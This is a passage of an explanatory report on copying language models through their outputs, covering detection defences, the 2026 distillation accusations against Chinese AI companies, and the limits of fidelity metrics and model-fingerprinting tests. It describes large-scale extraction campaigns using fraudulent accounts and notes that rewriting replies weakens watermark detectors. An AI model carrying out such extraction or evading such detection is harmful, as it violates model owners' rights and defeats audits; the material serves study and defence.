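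Another three methods hide a signal in the replies so that the owner can later recognise a copy. They hardly affected the copies' accuracy, but the signals seldom showed up in the copies. GINSEW found almost nothing here, although it had ranked every copied translator above every independent one when Zhao and colleagues tested it. A detector called Radioactivity gave a strong false positive, with a p-value of about 0.00000003, for a QEDKS copy trained on replies with no hidden signal. Rewriting the victim's replies before training lowered some detector scores, but it also made the copies less accurate and less faithful.

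The last defence, DuFFin, gives the victim and a suspect model the same multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers agree, so it is a simple fidelity test. It is also the only defence for which Liu and colleagues scored a starting model.

| Model | Agreement with the victim on 508 questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (the copies' starting model) | 27.8% |
| Copy, plain training | 25.2% |
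| Copy, SODA | 25.4% |
| Copy, QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.5% |

Two of the three copies agreed with the victim slightly less often than their starting model did. The highest agreement came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues used as an example of a model that was not a copy, but it belongs to the victim's own family and was trained by the same company. The result shows how easily someone using a fidelity test can mistake a shared origin for copying. Anyone who accuses a rival based on such a test needs to compare the rival's model with others of similar origin and ability.

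### The accusations of 2026

Copying general-purpose models became a diplomatic issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, the White House warned in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

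On September 8, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory, the NSA announced. MeriTalk reported that the advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

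OpenAI followed on September 30 with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' reasoning, which is hidden from customers. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). 新智元 reported that by November, OpenAI was banning thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week.

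China's Commerce Ministry has defended distillation as neutral and widely used, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had described it as standard practice in talks with the US in July. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objects to companies using it on Claude without permission.

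### Do the accusations show that anyone made a faithful copy?

These public accusations rest on counts of accounts, exchanges and tokens, and on technical traces of who sent the queries. Such evidence can show that a company collected a victim's output, but not how closely the company's own model resembles the victim. Showing that would require measuring the model's fidelity to the victim and comparing it with an independent model's. The White House's phrase "appear to match" refers to what the models can do, so it concerns task accuracy.

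Some details in Anthropic's account suggest that the companies were not trying to copy Claude faithfully. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company trying to reproduce one model's behaviour would have had little reason to mix in answers from another. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a model trained on grades does not have to write like the grader. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude to produce "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. The campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, so they more closely resemble Gudibande and colleagues' successful copying of one skill than their failed attempt to copy everything.

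Sources also disagree about whether a copy keeps the victim's safety training. Anthropic argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. But Gudibande and colleagues' copies became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. When Liang and colleagues used LoRD on prompts from a safety dataset, the average toxicity score also fell, from 7.9 to 3.6. Both claims could be true, because a copier who collects ordinary conversations also collects refusals, while one who collects only programming answers will see very few. A model with a low toxicity score may also still help somebody build a weapon, since the score doesn't test for that.

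The larger dispute is how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to answer that question before they decide on new restrictions. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A fidelity score would not settle the dispute, because a model can improve a great deal by learning from another's answers without coming to resemble it. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and the accused companies are the ones who could run it.

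## What do these scores miss about behaviour?

BLEU, ROUGE-L, SPICE and BERTScore each reduce many pairs of texts to one number, and copies that behave very differently can get the same score. In the invented examples below, the victim's output is the reference, so each score measures fidelity.

### Equal scores for unequal changes

Suppose the victim outputs "other places in the country had similar rooms". One copy replaces "similar" with "comparable", and another replaces it with "different". Both changes break the same n-grams, so both copies score 70.7 on BLEU and 87.5 on ROUGE-L, even though the second contradicts the victim. BERTScore can separate the two, but perhaps not by much. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences, so language models often give them similar vectors.

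In a summary, one changed word can reverse the main point. Suppose the victim writes "The company said profits rose 12% after it closed two factories":

| Copy's summary | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The company said profits fell 12% after it closed two factories. | 90.9 |
| After shutting two plants, the firm reported a 12% increase in earnings. | 17.4 |

The false summary scores five times as high as the true one. In a 60-word summary, the same mistake would leave ROUGE-L at 98.3. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about Apollo 11, in which an inaccurate answer that repeats the reference's phrase "primary purpose" gets a higher ROUGE score than a correct answer that uses "main goal".

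SPICE compares claims instead of phrases, but it has the same problem. "A dog chasing a cat" gives three tuples: (dog), (cat) and (dog, chasing, cat). The reversed scene, "A cat chasing a dog", shares the first two, so it scores 0.67. The paraphrase "A dog running after a cat" also scores 0.67, unless WordNet lists "run after" as a synonym of "chase".

SPICE also ignores fluency. "Girl standing on court" should produce the same tuples as "a girl standing on a court" and score 1, even if the victim always writes complete phrases. Parser errors distort the score when the copy's wording differs from the victim's, which is when a researcher most needs the score. Identical captions are unaffected because the parser makes the same mistake on both.

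### Low scores for the same meaning

A copy could also translate the sentence about rooms as "elsewhere in the country the rooms were much the same". This shares no four-word phrase with the victim's sentence, so its BLEU score is 0, or 16.8 with exponential smoothing. Its ROUGE-L score is 44.4. The copy that wrote "different rooms" scored far higher on both.

According to *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026), the main weakness of overlap metrics, which count shared words or characters, is that they give too little credit for legitimate variation in wording or grammar. The software can make the problem worse. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that the default ROUGE tokeniser discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE fails on Ukrainian. A copy could reproduce a Ukrainian summary word for word and still score 0.

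Whether a paraphrase should count against a copy depends on the purpose of the comparison. A traveller reading about hotel rooms would find the original model's sentence and the copy's paraphrase equally useful, but software that searches the translation for the word "similar" would work on only one of them.

### Averages that hide rare errors

Suppose a victim answers 1,000 inputs with 25 words each. One copy replaces a word with a harmless synonym in every output. Another reproduces 990 outputs exactly and changes one word in each of the other ten, so that "rose" becomes "fell", 15 becomes 50 or "always" becomes "never". If the changed words are in the middle of the outputs, the scores are:

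| Copy | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless synonym in all 1,000 outputs | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| A reversed fact in ten outputs | 99.9 | 99.96 |

For a service that translates medicine leaflets, the copy with the higher scores would be the dangerous one. BLEU gives a dose the same weight as "the", and most words in a text are common. *Macro-Average* (2021) found that BLEU mainly reflects fluency and grammar, while a score that gives every distinct word equal weight reflects meaning more. Ten wrong words among 25,000 would hardly change even that score.

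Sorting the outputs by score would expose these ten errors at once, because every other output is identical to the victim's. A real copy also makes many harmless changes, which can lower a sentence's score as much as an error does.

Evidence from translation suggests that BLEU is poor at picking out the worst outputs. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, looked at translations that a human rater had given less than 10 points out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For instance, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. For each metric, the researchers chose the cut-off score that best separated these failures from the other translations. The table shows F-scores for the detection, as percentages:

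| Translation from English into | Second human rater | Claude 4 | BLEU | Model that sees only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 86 | 73 | 18 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 61 | 39 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 49 | 35 | 26 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 77 | 80 | 76 |

The score of 80 for Arabic is unimpressive, since a model that never saw the translations scored 76. Probably so many translations were bad that flagging all of them would score about 76. The score of 18 for Serbian is puzzling, because a translation in the wrong alphabet should share almost no words with a Cyrillic reference.

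### Inputs outside the test set

Suppose a copy fails on a kind of sentence that appears in one in 1,000 customer requests. A random sample of 200 requests has an 82% chance of containing no such sentence, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. If the researcher tests the copy on news, where that kind of sentence never occurs, a larger test set won't reveal the failure.

The choice of inputs also affects how similar two systems appear. For the 2025 comparison at WMT, the organisers used a program to select source texts that would be hard to translate, then had people rate only the half that the systems had translated most differently. This helps rank translators because a passage that every system translates the same way doesn't separate them. Testing a copy on easy, common sentences has the opposite effect, because almost any two good systems will look alike on them. The copied clothing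 classifier, for example, agreed with its victim much less often on pictures altered to fool the victim than on ordinary ones.

### One output per input

Suppose a service samples its output and translates a warning as "not safe" 97% of the time and "safe" 3% of the time, while a copy writes "not safe" 70% of the time and "safe" 30%. With greedy decoding, both models write "not safe" and match perfectly. If the researcher instead samples one output from each, they match 69% of the time, so a perfect match is still the most likely result. The researcher would need repeated samples to see that the copy makes the dangerous mistake ten times as often.

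Over many inputs of this kind, the copy would match the victim less often than the victim matches itself. That would show that the two models differ, but not which inputs the copy is unreliable on or what it tends to write instead.

### Do the metrics agree with human judges?

Much of the evidence comes from WMT, whose organisers collect human ratings of translations each year and check which metrics agree with them. In 2022, Freitag, Rei and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in each translation, with serious errors counted more heavily (*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*). BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference, and the paper's subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU". The best metrics were neural networks trained on earlier human ratings. One of them, COMET-22, takes the source text, the reference and the translation as input.

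Two years later, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for a set of systems that included large language models. But in 2025, BLEU did better than COMET-22. The table shows roughly how often each metric and the human raters preferred the same system or passage. The 2024 column combines the results for systems and passages, and the two 2025 columns use different measures of agreement.

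| Metric | 2024, combined | 2025, whole systems | 2025, single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.558 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| BERTScore | 0.617 | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Model that sees only the translation | 0.650 | 0.572 | 0.494 |

BLEU scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. In 2024, it agreed with the raters less often than a model that saw only the translation and so could judge only how it read.

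Lavie and colleagues call BLEU's recovery in 2025 surprising and can explain only part of it. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, which made those metrics less trustworthy. Without the tuned systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769. The texts were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and the test covered 16 language pairs instead of three.

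BLEU succeeded at ranking whole systems, but small differences in score still meant little. Two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU before one could be 80% confident that human raters would also find a significant difference between them. Wallace and colleagues' copies of Google and Bing scored half a point lower than the originals, a difference that raters might not have noticed.

The quality of the references also matters. In three of the language pairs, raters ranked the human reference near the middle, behind several machine translations. BLEU's agreement with the raters was 0.151 lower in those pairs than in pairs where the reference ranked first. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations and that metrics fail to reflect this.

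Overlap metrics were still useful for ranking systems in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026) quotes that year's WMT results for chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words. The metric's agreement was 0.890 for whole systems and 0.601 for single passages.

Results outside WMT vary widely. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between BLEU and human ratings. However, the researchers chose four languages to cover a wide range of scores, and translations are easier to rank when some are good and others are bad. The reported p-value also implies only about seven data points. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares automatic scores with expert ratings of 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, and finds correlations of 0.45 for BLEU, 0.34 for ROUGE-L and 0.75 for BERTScore. *Open Machine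 Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU ranked translations from Spanish into Esperanto hardly better than chance, but ranked those from Esperanto into Spanish moderately well.

Some of this variation comes from how researchers combine the scores. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) recalculated chrF on 2023 WMT data. Averaging the scores of individual sentences, instead of pooling the counts over the whole test set, raised chrF's correlation with human ratings from 0.392 to 0.806.

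### Summaries and captions

*LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics with human judgements on seven collections of summaries. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, ROUGE-L had a Kendall correlation of 0.55 with the judgements, which means that they agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs if there were no ties. Metrics like ROUGE-L failed badly on long documents. SummaC-CV was the best metric for factual consistency on SummEval, at 0.65, but factual-consistency metrics worked poorly on specialised subjects such as patents.

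Metrics may also become less reliable as the texts improve. *References Matter* (2025) cites research from 2019 in which metrics that had agreed reasonably well with people on poor summaries tended to diverge on better ones. This matters for copying because a good copy of a good summariser produces mostly good summaries, so the remaining differences are the ones that metrics are worst at judging.

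For captions, the main evidence dates from 2016, when Anderson and colleagues reported that SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgements of whole captioning systems. The correlations for CIDEr and METEOR, two scores based on shared words, were 0.43 and 0.53. These results are about ranking systems, so they don't guarantee that SPICE can tell whether two individual captions describe the same scene. For radiology reports, as described earlier, studies disagree about which metric is best.

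Human judges are also an imperfect standard. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) ranks human raters alongside the metrics to show how much agreement is realistic. In an earlier comparison of this kind, the human ratings did very poorly, probably because the raters were careless.

### Quality is not fidelity

The raters in these studies judged how good each text was, not whether a copy behaved like its victim, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about fidelity scores. BLEU has the same trouble with synonyms and reversed meanings when it measures fidelity, but the best metric for quality may not be the best for fidelity.

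In the earlier example, the victim mistranslates "bass" as *lubina*. When BLEU is computed against the victim's translation, a copy that repeats the mistake scores 100 and a second copy that correctly writes *bajo* scores lower, which is the right order for fidelity. COMET-22 also uses the English source and is trained to predict how people would rate a translation, so it might give the second copy a higher score for being right, even though fidelity means matching the victim.

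The WMT studies also found that poor references make BLEU a less reliable measure of quality. This matters less in a test of fidelity, because the victim's translation is the correct reference for a copy, even when it contains mistakes.

To validate a fidelity metric, researchers would need to ask people different questions. They could show raters the original model's output and the copy's side by side, and ask whether a reader would draw the same conclusions from both, or whether both contain the same mistake. They could then check which metric best predicts the answers. A metric that predicts answers to the first question well might do badly on the second, because two translations can share an error and differ everywhere else.

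### The case for counting shared words

*Dynamic Meta-Metrics* attributes the continued use of BLEU and chrF at WMT to efficiency and tradition. Efficiency matters when a researcher scores several copies, baselines and training runs on thousands of outputs each. An ordinary computer can calculate BLEU and chrF quickly, without a GPU or a fee for each output.

Overlap metrics are also reproducible. Two people with the same texts and settings will get the same BLEU score. A language model acting as judge may score the same text differently each time, so *Hy-MT3*'s developers had theirs score each translation ten times to measure the variation. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reviews evidence that such judges are inconsistent, and that they can tell good summaries from bad ones but not which of the good ones is best. A judge may also score its own output, as happened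 when one team entered the same model in both the 2025 WMT translation contest and the contest for evaluating translations. A similar conflict of interest can arise when a language model compares a copy with its victim, if the judge is related to either of them.

BLEU's reliance on exact word matches is also useful when the victim's output is the reference. If "similar" and "comparable" are equally good, using the victim's word doesn't make the copy's translation better, but it is weak evidence that the copy learned from the victim. If a passage has ten such choices, an independent translator who picks each word half the time would match the victim on all ten in about one passage out of 1,000. Giving full credit for synonyms removes this evidence from the score.

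Real systems don't choose at random, so we still need to compare the copy's score with an independent model's. Unusually similar wording suggests that one model learned from the other, but different wording doesn't show that they behave differently. For example, the copies that Wallace and colleagues trained on misleading translations kept many of the original model's weaknesses.

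## Which other tests can show that two generators behave alike?

Checking whether a copy behaves like its victim requires tests that depend less on wording than BLEU or ROUGE-L do. Some require only text from both models, while others require token probabilities or the victim's weights. Most results can be interpreted only by comparing them with those of an independent model.

### Learned metrics and language-model judges

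The learned metric COMET-22 predicts how people would rate a translation. It may therefore give a low score to a copy that repeats the victim's mistake word for word, even when the victim's translation is the reference.

The researcher can check whether the metric's estimate of quality affects its similarity scores by scoring the victim's output against itself. If one sentence scores 0.95 and another 0.80, the difference must come from that estimate, because both matches are exact. Subtracting the victim's ordinary COMET score from the copy's doesn't solve the problem, since two equally good translations can have different meanings.

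A language model acting as a judge is more flexible because researchers can change the question. They usually ask the judge which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is correct. To measure fidelity, they can instead ask whether two outputs state the same facts or contain the same mistake.

The original question is risky because judges tend to favour models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked exam answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. A model's similarity to the judge correlated with its marks at 0.84 on average. Similar models were often more accurate too, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although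 the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the exam.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model acting as judge will accept a wrong answer that it would also give, so it overrates weaker models that share its mistakes. If the victim judges a copy's accuracy, the score therefore partly measures fidelity.

Asking a judge whether two outputs mean the same thing avoids some of this bias, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer. The judge can still miss a difference, especially in a subject it handles poorly. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against known answers for each model it marks. To check how well a judge measures fidelity, the researcher could include pairs that differ only by a changed dose or a deleted "not", and count how many the judge catches. Showing each pair in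 both orders would reveal a preference for the first or second position.

### Comparing whole distributions

If a service samples its output, comparing one reply from each model reveals little about how likely each model is to give a particular reply. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many replies to the same prompts to test whether two models have the same probabilities for every possible reply. The test is meant to help customers check whether a company hosting an open model is running the model it advertises.

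Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that returns the similarity of two texts. If P is the victim's distribution of replies and Q is the copy's, then

MMD = average k(two replies from P) + average k(two replies from Q) − 2 × average k(one reply from each)

If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. If replies resemble other replies from the same model more than they resemble replies from the other model, the MMD is positive. Gao and colleagues define the MMD as a squared distance.

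They mainly used the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Suppose each reply is a single word, a or b. The victim writes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the copy with 0.51 and 0.49. With greedy choice, both models always write a, so their outputs are identical. With sampling:

- Two replies from the victim match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
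- Two replies from the copy match with probability 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.50.
- One reply from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.508.

The MMD is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.508 = 0.30. For single words, this equals the sum of the squared differences in probability. Each of the two probabilities differs by 0.39, so the sum is 2 × 0.39² = 0.30.

Researchers estimate the MMD from samples, so the estimate is rarely exactly 0, even for identical models. To get a p-value, they can pool the two models' replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original estimate.

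The Hamming kernel treats each position separately, so it can miss differences between models. Suppose one model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. They never write the same reply, but each word is equally common at each position, so the MMD is 0. Other kernels can detect every difference in principle, but Gao and colleagues found that these kernels needed more samples.

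### What the test detected

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured it by having each model continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages. They changed the models either by adding a watermark or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer resources to run. With an average of ten replies per passage, the median power was 77.4%.

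Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test had 100% power for every pair of the 13 models compared, except for pairs within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% in some cases.

They then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies and offering four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the original by MMD, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. This does not show that the company had swapped the model, because a change of settings can also alter the distribution. Such a change could explain why the company's version gave less varied replies than the original.

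The audit also compared MMD with accuracy on a programming test. Services with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. In one comparison, two versions of a model had similar accuracy but a high MMD. Both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but one wrote plausible code with mistakes and the other wrote nonsense.

### Missed changes and false alarms

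Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same test much less reliable. For smaller models quantised to 8 bits, it detected the change less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. For larger models, the detection rate fell to about 5% when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised version. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the test is strong against 8-bit quantisation.

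Differences in software can also cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running the same two models and asked for greedy output. None of the replies exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers. Small rounding differences can change one token, and the rest of the text may then change too. Even the victim may therefore score below 100 against itself when both outputs are greedy.

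In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) traced a false alarm by the MMD test to a missing space. A service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position, and the test flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

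Their own test works as follows:

1. Send each prompt once to the model under test and 100 times to a trusted copy of the original.
2. Score all the replies by how far down the original's list of likely tokens their tokens come on average, using logarithms of the positions.
3. Find where the tested model's reply ranks among the original's 100, as a number between 0 and 1.
4. Check whether these ranks are spread evenly over many prompts, as they should be if the models are the same.

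Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on four prompts show no sign of a difference. Ranks of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 suggest that the tested model keeps writing text that would be unusual for the original.

The table shows the power of both tests against quantisation, averaged over cases in which anywhere from none to all of the replies came from the quantised model:

| Model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
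|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Neither test worked well against 8-bit quantisation, which supports Cai and colleagues. The rank-based test also needs the original model's weights, so the owner of a commercial translator could use it on a suspected copy, but an outside researcher could not.

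Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get a much more sensitive test by also controlling the randomness. A program that samples tokens uses random numbers, which anyone who knows the starting seed can reproduce. They rerun the original model with the service's seed and check whether it would have picked the same tokens. An honest service matches on more than 98% of them. This check separates a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

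This seed-based test is less suitable for copies because the copy's owner would have to use a known seed, and if the two models have different lists of tokens, the same random numbers won't apply to the same words. Karvonen and colleagues also found that running one model on different software could change its output about as much as a mild form of quantisation did. They let the user decide which differences are acceptable.

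### Why these tests are too strict for a copy

All these tests assume that the two models are identical and look for evidence that they differ. That is sensible for a customer who paid for a particular model. But a copy has different weights and learned from a limited number of replies, so its probabilities will almost certainly differ somewhat from the victim's. With enough samples, a test that can detect such differences will reject even an excellent copy.

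Suppose the victim writes "similar" 90% of the time and "comparable" 10%, while the copy's rates are 88% and 12%. A standard test of the two percentages, with 100 replies from each model, would detect the difference only about 7% of the time. With about 3,800 replies from each, it would detect it 80% of the time. Whether the same copy passes therefore depends mainly on how many replies the researcher collects.

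Very little extra training is enough to make a model fail the MMD test. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B further on 1,000 examples, using small adjustments. After one pass of 42 steps through the data, the test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even when the extra training was on computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages.

Knowing how much a copy differs from the victim is more useful than a verdict of "same" or "different". The MMD can serve as a distance, but a value such as 0.03 is hard to interpret without at least two reference points, the MMD between two samples of the victim's own outputs and the MMD between the victim and independent models.

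In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) provides points for comparing general language models. He gave 165 models simple requests, such as naming a random number, colour or animal, in four languages. Models are poor at choosing randomly. Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time it had to name a number from 1 to 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly picked 47.

Bruckner compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. These are the median distances:

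| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model on two companies' servers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The first distance is above 0 mostly because each half contains few answers. A copy at a distance of 0.30 from its victim would have closed about half the gap between 0.463 and 0.140. This fraction is easier to interpret than a failed test, though it applies only to these requests. Asking for a random animal wouldn't work with a copied translator, but a researcher could compare how often it and the victim choose each of several equally good translations of a word.

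### Shared mistakes

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Their mistakes are more informative, but two models can make the same mistake by chance.

Suppose the victim and the copy each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, and each gets 100 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 questions. If they also chose among the three wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those.

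Error consistency, a measure that Goel and colleagues describe, adjusts for this. Let c be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e the share expected by chance:

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. In this example, e = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A consistency of 0 means the models' results overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

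Two models that give different wrong answers still count as consistent under this formula. Goel and colleagues therefore propose CAPA, which counts only matching answers as agreement and can also use the models' probabilities. The invented results below use the version without probabilities.

| Model compared with the victim | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
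| Model with unrelated mistakes | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Real independent model | 40 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Copy | 50 | 45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because real models' mistakes are seldom unrelated. Some questions are hard for every model, and some wrong options are especially plausible. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on a set of four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The 45 shared wrong answers in the example are therefore much less surprising than a chance level of 3 would suggest.

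Researchers have started to account for this in their baselines. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how tempting each wrong answer is from how often other models agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions to control for habits such as favouring option B. In a small test on 46 questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic still appeared to share some of their confident mistakes.

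A translation can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question, so a shared translation mistake can be stronger evidence that two models behave alike. For example, Systran and its copy both turned "boson" into "son". Suppose a researcher lists 20 odd mistakes by a victim model before looking at the copy, and finds that independent translators make each one 2% of the time. An independent model would make 0.4 of them on average. If the mistakes are unrelated to one another, the probability that it makes eight or more is less than one in 100 million.

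### Probing names, numbers and negation

A random test set may contain few of the words that matter most. Researchers can instead write inputs that each test one thing, and score only that part of the output. To test numbers, they could write sentences about doses and use a program to check whether the translation preserves each dose. Harmless changes elsewhere in the sentence don't affect the score.

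Suppose a researcher sends 200 sentences containing "not" to a victim model and two copies, and each of the three loses the negation in ten of them. The first copy fails on eight of the same sentences as the victim, while the second fails on ten different ones. Both copies are as accurate as the victim on these sentences, but only the first shares its weakness. If failures were independent, each copy would share an average of 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 failures with the victim.

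The researcher can also test both models on pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, for example by changing "15 mg" to "50 mg", swapping two names or removing a "not", and compare how each model's output changes. If the victim handles "15" correctly but turns "50" into "15", a faithful copy should do the same.

The inputs need to be difficult enough to separate the models. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which describes a way to identify the model behind a service, notes that even one model's answers vary widely when it is asked for a romantic poem, while nearly all models give the same answer about who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. Neither prompt is therefore a good probe. For translation, the best inputs are probably ones that the victim translates the same way every time but other good systems translate differently.

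### Behavioural fingerprints

A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in a model's replies that identifies that model or related ones. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes fingerprints based on replies to specially designed prompts, on how a model reasons through logic problems, and on how it recalls facts about particular subjects.

In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared how two models' replies changed after small spelling errors were added to programming prompts. They turned each model's replies into vectors and measured each change by subtracting the vector for the original prompt from the vector for the altered one. The fingerprint compares the two models' changes for each altered prompt, after each model's average change is removed. A high score means that the same spelling errors affected both models similarly.

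They tested it on 13 original models and 149 others, including some that other developers had made by modifying the originals. AUROC is the probability that a modified version of the original scores higher than an unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Access | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Text | 0.661 |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 |
| SetPrint with the changes shuffled | Text | 0.494 |
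| REEF | Model internals | 0.896 |

The shuffled result shows that the match between individual changes matters. The MMD test did poorly because it was designed to detect any difference, including those between a modified model and its original. SetPrint did better, but it identified only 40% of the modified models when false accusations were limited to 1%.

Bruckner's test, which compares models' one-word answers, has similar limits and can miss that two models are related. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, apparently because later training had overwritten the pattern in its answers.

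A close match doesn't reveal how two models are related. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from a Qwen3 model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Qwen3's weights are public, so if the two are related, nobody needed to copy Qwen3 through its replies. Bruckner presents such results as statistical anomalies rather than accusations.

### Was one model trained on the other's output?

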